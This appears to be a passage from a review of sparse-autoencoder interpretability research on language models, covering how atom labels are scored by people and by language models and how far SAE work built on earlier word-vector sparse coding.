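The highest possible total is 14, because the fourth criterion applies only when the third score is less than perfect. The median score was 12 for atoms and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis. The interpretations fitted weaker activity less well than strong activity. Bricken and colleagues suggest this could mean that some atoms point in slightly the wrong direction.

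This is the most thorough human test in either literature, because it covers weak activity and effects on the model as well as top examples. But its only judge was an author of the paper, and he scored only 412 intervals from 162 atoms and neurons.

### Labels written by a language model

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published a way to automate both the labelling and the testing, and applied it to neurons. Cunningham and colleagues used it on SAE atoms that same year, with these steps:

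1. Run the model on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long. Record the atom's activity on every token and rescale it to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activity. Show five of them to GPT-4, with the number for each token, and ask when the atom is active. The answer is the label.
3. Give the label to GPT-3.5, without the true numbers, and have it predict the atom's activity on each token of ten other fragments. Five of these are highly activating and five are random.
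4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activity. This is the atom's score.

Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 for the predictions too. Cunningham and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5 because the method needs the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, which OpenAI did not make available for GPT-4 at the time.

Here are the results for the first five atoms in one of their dictionaries:

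| GPT-4's label, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number "5", and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The label about actions is vague enough to fit almost any sentence, and its score is below zero. The legal label sounds much better, and a reader would probably have accepted it without the test, but it predicts the atom's activity poorly.

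Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 SAE atoms with 150 directions from each of several other methods, including single coordinates, random directions and principal components. The SAE atoms scored highest in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth and almost disappeared in the last layer. SAEs may work less well there, or the test may be at fault, because atoms near the output are often easiest to describe by what they make the model predict, and the test didn't show GPT-4 those effects. Bills and colleagues had found that GPT-4's labels were nearly as good as the average person's, but that language models sometimes missed patterns involving the previous or next token.

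The choice of test fragments also affects the scores. Suppose an atom is active throughout passages full of numbers, but more strongly on some tokens than others. The label "numbers" will separate those passages from random ones and get a good score, even if it explains none of the variation within them. When Cunningham and colleagues repeated the test with only random fragments, all the scores were much lower, but SAE atoms still scored highest.

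The procedure does not score rare atoms, meaning those active in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments. The 50,000 fragments contain 3.2 million tokens, so an atom that responds to one token in a million would be active about three times. As dictionaries grow, more of their atoms are too rare to score, and labelling them requires searching far more text.

Bricken and colleagues used Claude both to label the atoms and to predict their activity from the labels. They tested each label on 60 nine-token examples, half of them drawn from across the atom's range of activity. Atoms did much better than neurons, as they had in the human test.

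They also tested whether a label predicts an atom's effect. A language model was given the label and a token, and predicted whether the atom makes that token more likely to come next. Half of the tokens were those the atom promotes most and half were random, so guessing would give 50%. The predictions were right 74% of the time for atoms and 58% for neurons. Claude had written the labels from the text that activates each atom, so this result shows that many atoms affect the output in ways that fit what activates them. However, the atoms came from a one-layer model, where an atom's effect on the output is unusually direct.

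### Scoring a label by its hits and misses

Predicting a number for every token is slow, and a label like "legal terms" gives little help in choosing between a 4 and a 7. Later tests use simpler questions. In detection scoring, a language model receives the label and a set of passages and predicts which passages activate the atom. In fuzzing, a related test, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether the label fits them.

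These answers are right or wrong, so researchers can summarise them with an F1 score. It combines precision, the share of predicted passages that really activate the atom, with recall, the share of activating passages that the judge found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

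Suppose an atom responds only to citations of court cases, and a language model labels it "legal text". The label is too broad. The score depends on which passages the judge sees:

| Test passages | Hits | False alarms | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 that activate the atom, 10 random ones with no legal text | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 that activate it, 5 contracts, 5 random ones | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.80 |
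| 10,000 as they occur, of which 10 activate it and 90 contain other legal text | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0.18 |

The broad label gets a perfect score in the first test because none of the random passages fit it without activating the atom. The contracts in the second test show that the label is too broad, but not how much too broad. In ordinary text, nine out of ten passages that fit the label don't activate the atom.

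A label can also be too narrow. If the label were "citations of the US Supreme Court" and fitted six of the ten activating passages, the first test would give six hits, four misses and an F1 score of 0.75. This is lower than the broad label's score, so testing with random passages favours broad labels. A judge who answers "yes" to every passage in the first test would get 0.67 without reading the label. F1 scores, including those that O'Neill and colleagues reported for GPT-2, therefore mean little unless the reader knows how the researchers chose the passages.

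### Language models as intrusion judges

A low score can mean that an atom has no clear meaning or that the language model wrote a poor label. To avoid this ambiguity, Paulo and Belrose returned to the intrusion test, which needs no label, in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025). In their version, which uses passages instead of words, the judge sees several passages that activate an atom and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out.

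They gave the test to both people and language models, and compared the results with other scores for the same atoms.

| Method | Correlation with human intrusion scores |
|---|---|
| Intrusion, judged by a language model | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 |

Example embedding needs no label, and it is faster than prompting a large model because it uses a small model to turn passages into vectors.

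A correlation of 0.84 is high enough for a language model to replace human judges when comparing large groups of atoms. It is less reliable for a single atom, because about 30% of the variation in the human scores remains unexplained, although some of that is probably noise in the human answers. Detection shares only a quarter of its variation with the human scores, but this doesn't make it wrong, because it measures the label as well as the atom. A dictionary could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other, so an intrusion result from 2015 and a detection result from 2025 aren't directly comparable.

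Human and machine judges can both miss an atom's weaker activity if they see only its strongest examples. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* therefore tested different parts of each atom's range of activity and found that stronger activity was easier to interpret. Jermyn's scores had shown the same pattern.

### Good scores from random networks

A label can be accurate without describing anything the network has learned. To check for this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their transformer and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Shuffling keeps the values of the weights but destroys their arrangement, which removes whatever the model had learned.

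Many of the resulting atoms responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Such atoms are easy to label whether or not the network has learned anything. Other atoms responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of computer code or LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of them. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the tokens in the text alone would.

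Heap, Lawson and colleagues drew a general conclusion from this kind of comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), originally titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". The new title emphasizes the metrics, which seems right, because a random network still turns each token into a different vector, and an SAE can recover the tokens from those vectors. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines more broadly whether SAEs beat random baselines.

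The original word intrusion test was less prone to this problem. If every word had a random vector, an atom's top four words would be unrelated, and judges would do no better than guessing. With activations, the top four passages for a single-token atom all contain the same token, so a judge could easily find the intruder even in a random network. Intrusion tests on passages therefore need a random control as much as label scores do.

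Comparison with a random network also helps in interpreting a good score. If atoms from a trained network average 0.7 and atoms from a random one average 0.65, most of the 0.7 comes from the text and from how easy tokens are to describe. The difference between the scores is better evidence of what the network has learned, and the effect of removing an atom is better still.

### Reading an atom from the weights

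Liu and Deng (2026) argue in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that labels based on activity describe when an atom is active but not what it does. They cite work showing that such labels are often oversimplified, and that giving the labelling model more context can make its labels vaguer. Their alternative uses only the weights of the SAE and the language model, without text or a labelling model.

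For each atom, they calculate two lists of scores, with one score per token in the vocabulary:

$$s_{\text{in}} = E\,w, \qquad s_{\text{out}} = U\,\text{norm}(d)$$

Here *w* is the atom's encoder weights and *d* is its direction. Each row of *E* is the vector the language model uses to represent a token as input, and each row of *U* is the vector it uses to predict that token as output. The function "norm" is the rescaling the model applies just before its output. Tokens with high input scores tend to activate the atom, and the atom makes tokens with high output scores more likely.

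One atom in Gemma-2-9B has the top output tokens "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Arora and colleagues had already described their atoms by the nearest words, but they had only one list to read because a static word vector has no separate output side.

Liu and Deng call an atom semantic if its top tokens are spelled alike, have similar vectors, and stand out clearly from the rest of the vocabulary. By this standard, about a quarter of the atoms in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B are readable from their output tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rises from almost none in the first layers to more than half in the last. Many atoms are readable from their input tokens in the early layers, but hardly any are after the first third of the network.

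To check the classification, they had another language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, judge equal numbers of semantic and non-semantic atoms without telling it which were which. The two methods agreed on about 92% of the atoms, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.83. They also removed semantic atoms one at a time and measured how much the score of each atom's top token changed. The change was larger for the semantic atom than for a comparable non-semantic atom in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer.

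Some atoms that have no clear tokens steer attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens. Liu and Deng calculated how each atom would affect what the next layer's attention heads search for and find. Removing the atoms they picked out typically changed the predicted attention at least nine times as much as removing comparable atoms did. A label based on the text that activates such an atom could be accurate and still leave out the atom's main role.

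This is better evidence of an atom's effect than any label score, but it has limits. The researchers set the thresholds for "semantic" using the median values at one layer, so the figure of a quarter depends partly on that choice. The requirement for similar spelling excludes atoms that promote varied words on one subject. The removal tests used the passage that activated each atom most strongly, so they don't show what an atom does when it is only weakly active. The 0.83 measures agreement with a language model, not with people.

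### Coverage against certainty

People can judge only a small number of atoms, and the published tests show how small:

| Work | Judge | Atoms judged | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues, GloVe | three people | 25 of 3,000 | 0.8% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, GloVe | crowd workers | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |
| Bricken and colleagues, human test | one researcher | fewer than 162 of 4,096 | under 4% |
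| O'Neill and colleagues, GPT-2 SAE | GPT-4o | 500 of 16,896 | 3% |
| Liu and Deng | calculation from weights | all | 100% |

A small random sample is enough to estimate how coherent atoms are on average, but it almost certainly won't include the particular atom someone wants to use. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had about 12 million active atoms. Getting three human answers for each would require about 36 million answers, nearly 7,000 times as many as in the whole SPINE study.

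Language models make that scale possible, but running them costs money. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues estimated that predicting the activity of 100,000 atoms on every token of one 4,096-token passage would cost $12,500 to $25,000. Researchers have therefore tested labels on small samples of text, and sometimes on small samples of atoms, as O'Neill and colleagues did. Detection and fuzzing need fewer answers per atom, and Paulo and colleagues have since used automated methods to interpret millions of atoms.

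Nobody has read most of the labels that language models write for atoms, and the models that score those labels also make mistakes. If one language model writes a label and a similar model tests it, both may overlook the same pattern, and the score won't reflect the omission. Human judges make mistakes too, as SPINE's crowd workers did when they agreed on the wrong words, but researchers could measure those mistakes because they knew which word was the intruder. Researchers can also estimate the error in a language model's scores by having people judge a random sample of the atoms it has scored, as in the 2025 intrusion study, and comparing the two sets of answers.

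## Which earlier findings were cited, found again or not taken up

SAE researchers differ widely in how much of the earlier work they cite. Bricken and colleagues cite six of the seven main works on word vectors and BERT, while Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper came out at about the same time, cite one. But researchers can cite a paper and ignore its findings, or use an idea without knowing where it first appeared, so each finding has to be traced separately.

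### What a citation can prove

Later researchers cited some earlier findings, found others again, and did not take up the rest. Each of these claims needs different evidence. A reference shows that someone cited a finding, but it is weak evidence of influence unless the citing paper also explains what it used. To show that someone found a result again, you need results from both periods that match in substance as well as in name, and no documented link between them. The claim that nobody took up a finding is the hardest to support, because a single overlooked paper would refute it, so it is safer to make that claim about particular papers than about a whole field.

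A missing citation doesn't prove that researchers were unaware of earlier work or that they copied it. They may have known the work and left it out, or drawn on the same source as the earlier researchers. Faruqui et al. (2015), Elhage et al. (2022) and Cunningham et al. (2023) all cite Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper on overcomplete sparse coding, and that shared source could explain much of what their methods have in common.

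### Who cites whom

Six of the seven earlier works are by Murphy, Faruqui, Arora, Subramanian, Zhang, Yun and their respective colleagues. In the seventh, from 2019, Panigrahi et al. looked for similar structure in word vectors with latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model. The table shows which of the seven appear in the reference lists of Elhage et al. and Cunningham et al., and in the related-work section of Bricken et al.

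| Earlier work | Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues, 2012 | no | no | no |
| Faruqui and colleagues, 2015 | no | no | yes |
| Arora and colleagues, 2016 | no | no | yes |
| Subramanian and colleagues (SPINE), 2017 | no | no | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | no | no | yes |
| Panigrahi and colleagues, 2019 | no | no | yes |
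| Yun and colleagues, 2021 | no | yes | yes |

The first column may understate what Elhage and colleagues knew. *Notes from the original paper*, a reader's summary of their work, has a list headed "Feature superposition in other places" that begins with the word-sense paper by Arora and colleagues. The reader probably copied that entry from a link in the web version, and such a link wouldn't appear in a list of references. The 57 references also include a 2019 paper on storing many whole models in one set of weights. Three of the four people who wrote Zhang and colleagues' paper on word vectors also worked on the 2019 paper.

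Citations of the early work after 2023 are scattered but not rare. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), Klindt and colleagues, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) all cite the word-sense paper. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), which studies how SAE atoms are arranged in space, cites Zhang and colleagues as well as Yun and colleagues. *Dictionary Learning* (2025), a theoretical paper, cites Faruqui and colleagues.

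Some of the researchers also knew each other's work directly. Bricken and colleagues thank Bruno Olshausen for detailed comments, and Klindt and colleagues thank both Olshausen and Zeyu Yun. Yann LeCun, who helped develop learned encoders in 2008 and 2010, co-authored the 2021 paper on BERT, so the earlier group knew about encoders too. They used an iterative solver instead, which was feasible for their 40 million activations.

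Bricken and colleagues cite the early papers but don't compare results with them. To argue that their atoms aren't specific to one model, they look for similar ones in other studies. They find matches for their base64, hexadecimal and all-capitals atoms among neurons in Anthropic's earlier models, and for their German atom in another SAE study. They also compare their atoms for places with "region neurons" in a model trained on images and text, and note that they found nothing like that model's emotion neurons. They don't include the atoms that Yun and colleagues had found in BERT with nearly the same method, which would have been a useful test, although a one-layer model might not contain anything like BERT's atoms for repetition or biographies.

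### Superposition before 2022

The most important idea the two literatures share is superposition. In the abstract of their 2016 paper, Arora and colleagues report that a word's senses "reside in linear superposition" within its vector and that simple sparse coding can approximately recover them. Six years later, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they knew of two separate origins of the idea in neural networks, and they did not include the work on word senses. The origins they named were the discovery of neurons with several unrelated meanings and the paper on storing many models in one set of weights.

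The two claims overlap but aren't the same. A static vector mixes several senses, but a single occurrence of "tie" normally has only one. Elhage and colleagues ask when a network benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions, and their answer depends on how rarely the features are active. Compressed sensing theory gives them a limit. If each of *m* features is active with probability *p*, a network with *n* dimensions can recover them only if, up to a constant factor,

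$$n \ge -\,m\,p\,\ln p$$

For features active 1% of the time, this allows about 22 features per dimension, and for features active 0.1% of the time, about 145. By this formula, the number of recoverable features grows only in proportion to *n*, much more slowly than the number of nearly perpendicular directions. The paper on word senses does not explain when superposition is beneficial. But it already includes the term, the weighted sum and the use of sparse coding to separate the sum into its components, so those parts of the idea were not new in 2022.

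The later researchers also started from a different question, namely why a neuron responds to several things. Elhage and colleagues compare the simplest version of their toy model to word vectors and the residual stream, then say they also want, "perhaps primarily", to understand layers with neurons. Word vectors have no neurons, so researchers asking that question wouldn't naturally look for the answer in a paper on word senses.

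### Seven findings and what became of them

| Finding | Earlier source | Later appearance | Evidence of a link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative codes | Murphy, 2012; Faruqui, 2015 | SAEs with ReLU, 2023 | none | found again |
| Autoencoders for word vectors | SPINE, 2017 | SAEs for activations, from 2022 | citation in 2023 | cited |
| One dictionary for all layers | Yun, 2021 | crosscoders, 2024 | explicit credit | cited |
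| Intrusion tests | Chang, 2009; Murphy, 2012 | language models as judges, 2025 | citation of Chang in 2025 | not taken up until 2025 |
| Classical solvers | K-SVD, 2006; FISTA | trials before 2023; revival from 2024 | explicit discussion | cited |
| Frequency weighting | Yun, 2021 | none in the main 2023 papers | none | not taken up |
| Binary codes | Faruqui, 2015 | none in the main 2023 papers | none | not taken up |

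**Non-negative codes.** SAEs use ReLU, so they rule out negative coefficients, as the older methods did. For ReLU, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 1975 paper on a neural network called the cognitron, and Bricken and colleagues justify their encoder by its similarity to an MLP layer. The constraint therefore came into SAEs with standard neural network components. The only thing lost by missing the earlier source may be the argument for keeping the constraint in methods such as DB-KSVD, which allows negative coefficients.

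Bricken and colleagues cite SPINE and mention that it used a sparse autoencoder, but for their choice of method they point to Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They credit Conjecture's researchers with concentrating on SAEs while they were still exploring several approaches. Anthropic's results on superposition had motivated Conjecture's work. Its researchers made artificial activations from known features and found that a single-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty could recover them, "contrary to some initial expectations". SPINE had already shown that a similar autoencoder finds readable atoms in real word vectors, which might have raised those expectations. The documented line of influence runs from toy models to Conjecture to the 2023 papers, with SPINE acknowledged afterwards.

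The details of SPINE had less influence than its general approach. Bricken and colleagues suggest sparsity penalties other than L1 as future work, and mention earlier research that made neurons more interpretable by adding noise. In SPINE, Subramanian and colleagues had already tried both on word vectors and rejected L1. Bricken and colleagues also cite Makhzani and Frey's TopK autoencoder as an attempt at disentanglement, the search for a small set of separate factors behind the data, but they used L1. Gao and colleagues made TopK a standard choice for SAEs the next year.

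**One dictionary for all layers.** Cunningham and colleagues call their approach "similar" to that of Yun and colleagues, but note that the earlier work covered all layers at once. Cunningham and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each layer. To connect the layers, they took a last-layer atom in Pythia-70M that promotes closing parentheses and collected contexts where its activation was at least half its maximum. They removed each atom in the previous layer in turn, ranked those atoms by how much their removal weakened the parenthesis atom, and repeated the process for earlier layers. Many of the atoms they found had counterparts in other layers with similar meanings and often similar directions. Yun and colleagues had built that similarity into their method by using the same atoms for every layer.

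Cunningham and colleagues proposed using atoms from neighbouring layers during training, and crosscoders did this in 2024, with credit to Yun and colleagues. The idea took three years to return, but each step is documented. The BERT dictionary may have looked like a weak precedent because Bricken and colleagues describe it as undercomplete, meaning that it has fewer atoms than dimensions. That would matter more for the theory of superposition than for readability, because Cunningham and colleagues found that even undercomplete dictionaries got similar scores in automated interpretation.

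The word intrusion test is the clearest case of researchers citing a paper but not taking up one of its tools. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues cited two papers that used the test, one by Faruqui and colleagues and one by Subramanian and colleagues, but didn't use it. They complained that they were "wandering in the dark" because they had no systematic way to tell whether their atoms were good, and had long looked for a single measure without finding a satisfactory one. NLP researchers were still using the test in 2022, when Prouteau and colleagues applied it to word vectors from a large French corpus.

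Intrusion tests may not have solved the problem Bricken and colleagues faced. Tests on passages are too easy for single-token atoms, and they don't measure an atom's effect on the model, which the group wanted its measure of interpretability to include. The tests would still have been an additional check that took little effort.

SAE researchers knew about the classical solvers for sparse coding. Elhage and colleagues expected that applying sparse coding to a large model would mean factoring a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, perhaps into something a thousand times larger. They called this a major engineering challenge. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods and explain why they gave them up, but provide no figures. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2006 paper on efficient sparse coding algorithms. The older method in their comparison was independent component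 analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are distributed as differently as possible from a bell curve. ICA did about as well as the SAE at layer 4 of Pythia-70M, although it converged so slowly that they gave it only about 4 million activations. Their main comparison doesn't include an iterative solver like the one Yun and colleagues used.

So the solvers belong with the cited findings, but in 2023 the field had no published comparison on real activations. Other researchers had to take the decision on trust until the tests of 2024 and 2025.

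**Frequency weighting.** Under Yun and colleagues' weighting of 1/√*f* for a token of frequency *f*, all the occurrences of a token together have a weight of

$$f \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{f}} = \sqrt{f}$$

With weighting, a word that is 10,000 times as common as another has 100 times as much influence on the dictionary, instead of 10,000 times as much. Bricken and colleagues minimise a plain average over all activations, so every occurrence of "the" has full weight. Weighting might have reduced the number of atoms for "the" in their larger dictionaries and left more for rarer patterns.

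There is also a reason not to weight tokens when the aim is to replace a layer's activations without harming the model's predictions on ordinary text, since common tokens should then count as often as they occur. Yun and colleagues wanted instead to visualise what BERT represents. A simple way to test the idea would be to train two SAEs that differ only in the weights, then compare both their atoms and their reconstructions.

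**Binary codes.** Faruqui and colleagues found that a classifier did slightly better when its input showed only which atoms were active, not how strongly. SAE researchers had good reason not to take this up, because an SAE needs those strengths to reconstruct the activation. Bricken and colleagues also think the strengths carry meaning. They report that an atom's level of activity often seems to correspond to "intensity" or "confidence", and they count this as evidence for superposition. They also found some atoms that were close to binary, such as those for the successive words of a software licence. Some SAE researchers return to on-or-off answers when they test labels.

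### The charge of repetition

The complaint that AI safety researchers repeat outside work came from within their own community as well as from NLP. In 2023, one critic in the safety community argued that it was too closed and that its senior members often told newcomers to start projects instead of reading. The critic's main example was a problem that mainstream machine learning researchers had written about since 2012 as "entangled" representations, and that safety researchers wrote about as "polysemantic" neurons and "superposition". The critic pointed out that Arora and colleagues had used the word "superposition" first, but acknowledged that Elhage and colleagues discussed related work much more thoroughly than earlier papers had. Some readers replied that restating an old idea can be valuable, and others doubted that particular precedents addressed the same problem.

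Bricken and colleagues give a reason to think that "the same problem" overstates the similarity. Research on disentanglement usually looks for as many factors as the space has dimensions, but superposition implies that there are more features than dimensions. If so, forcing a network to keep its features apart would make it lose some of them. The critic's example works better for word vectors, where Arora and colleagues had already looked for far more atoms than dimensions.

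When Cunningham and colleagues presented their paper online in 2023, a reader made a milder version of the complaint, saying that the paper seemed to have no related-work section and that most of the citations in its introduction were to other safety groups. The reader also listed seven papers on sparse networks. One of the researchers replied that they had searched for work on sparse coding and on decomposing activations and had found little beyond Yun and colleagues, but admitted not knowing most of the seven and promised to add more background. They did so in the October 2023 version, which has a related-work section that cites three of the seven.

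All three are about building sparsity into a network during training. None of the reader's seven papers was about word vectors, so the revised version still left out Faruqui, Arora, SPINE and Zhang. The authors, who had searched in good faith, and the well-read outsider who corrected them both missed the closest earlier work. This suggests that the word-vector papers were hard to find when looking for work on interpreting a language model's activations, because their titles and abstracts are about word meaning.

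Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why the two communities knew so little about each other. Around 2020, most interpretability research was about image classifiers, and the usual method was to highlight the pixels that mattered most. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" at that time to distinguish the study of a network's internal mechanisms from this method. The approach was new in computer vision, but NLP researchers had been studying the internal vectors, neurons and attention patterns of language models since about 2016. They had a popular workshop from 2018 and their own track at a main conference from 2020. When Olah's group turned from images to language in 2021, it entered a field that already had similar goals and methods.

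Both communities contributed to the separation. Some people in the safety community argued against publishing at all because they feared that their findings would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know the new community existed, and its members may have mistaken these researchers' silence for lack of interest. A popular guide also credited activation patching, which swaps activations between two runs of a model, to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

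The complaints became public once the newer community began publishing at conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected social media posts, including one by the NLP researcher Shauli Ravfogel about a 2023 post that used an autoencoder. Ravfogel wrote that many of the 2023 post's claims "were published in the past" and suspected that many of its findings didn't need the autoencoder. That suspicion can be tested, and Deng and colleagues' results with an older algorithm on BERT's activations give it some support.

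The earlier findings had been in print for years without attracting a large group of people to extend them to bigger models, and the newcomers supplied that group. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite seven works from 2018 to 2023 as examples of NLP's long interest in sparse encoding, and eleven, all from 2024, as examples of work inspired by Bricken and colleagues. Neither list is complete, but the later work clearly appeared faster.

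### Whether neglect cost time

Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the division leads to "duplicated research efforts", but they don't estimate how much time was lost. Measuring a delay would require knowing what SAE researchers would have done if they had read the earlier papers, though the dates set some limits on how long it could have been.

Yun and colleagues published their work on BERT in March 2021. Eighteen months later, Elhage and colleagues proposed three ways to deal with superposition: train models that don't have it, find an overcomplete dictionary after training, or combine the two. They wrote that all three begin to look "very difficult" for serious networks. Yun and colleagues had already run sparse coding on a real transformer with modest hardware, and knowing this might have made the second option look more promising.

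Anthropic's researchers also spent a significant amount of time on the first option. It failed for a reason that Bricken and colleagues illustrate with a tiny model. Suppose that four features are equally common, that each calls for a different next token, and that the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model can predict that feature's token with certainty but must split its probability equally among three tokens in the other cases, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features, even when there is no superposition. The earlier work on word vectors couldn't have revealed this problem, because it decomposed finished vectors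 and didn't try to change how a network learns.

Conjecture tested SAEs on artificial data before the end of 2022, a few months after the toy models appeared, and the 2023 papers followed within another year. Any delay to the start of SAE research after September 2022 was therefore short. Much of that year went into work that the older papers couldn't have replaced, such as training on billions of activations and building tools to inspect thousands of atoms.

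The L1 penalty makes coefficients too small, and this shrinkage is a more likely example of a problem that earlier work could have helped SAE researchers avoid. Arora and colleagues had avoided it in 2016 by fixing the number of active atoms. Bricken and colleagues cite both that paper and the TopK autoencoder, yet SAE researchers relied mainly on L1 until 2024. Switching earlier could have saved a year or so of training SAEs with shrunken coefficients, although a fixed count suits words better than tokens.

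The classic solvers took longer to come back into use. DB-KSVD appeared two years after Bricken and colleagues had set them aside. For most of that time the obstacle was speed, because ordinary implementations of KSVD were too slow for millions of activations, and reading the 2006 paper would not have fixed that.
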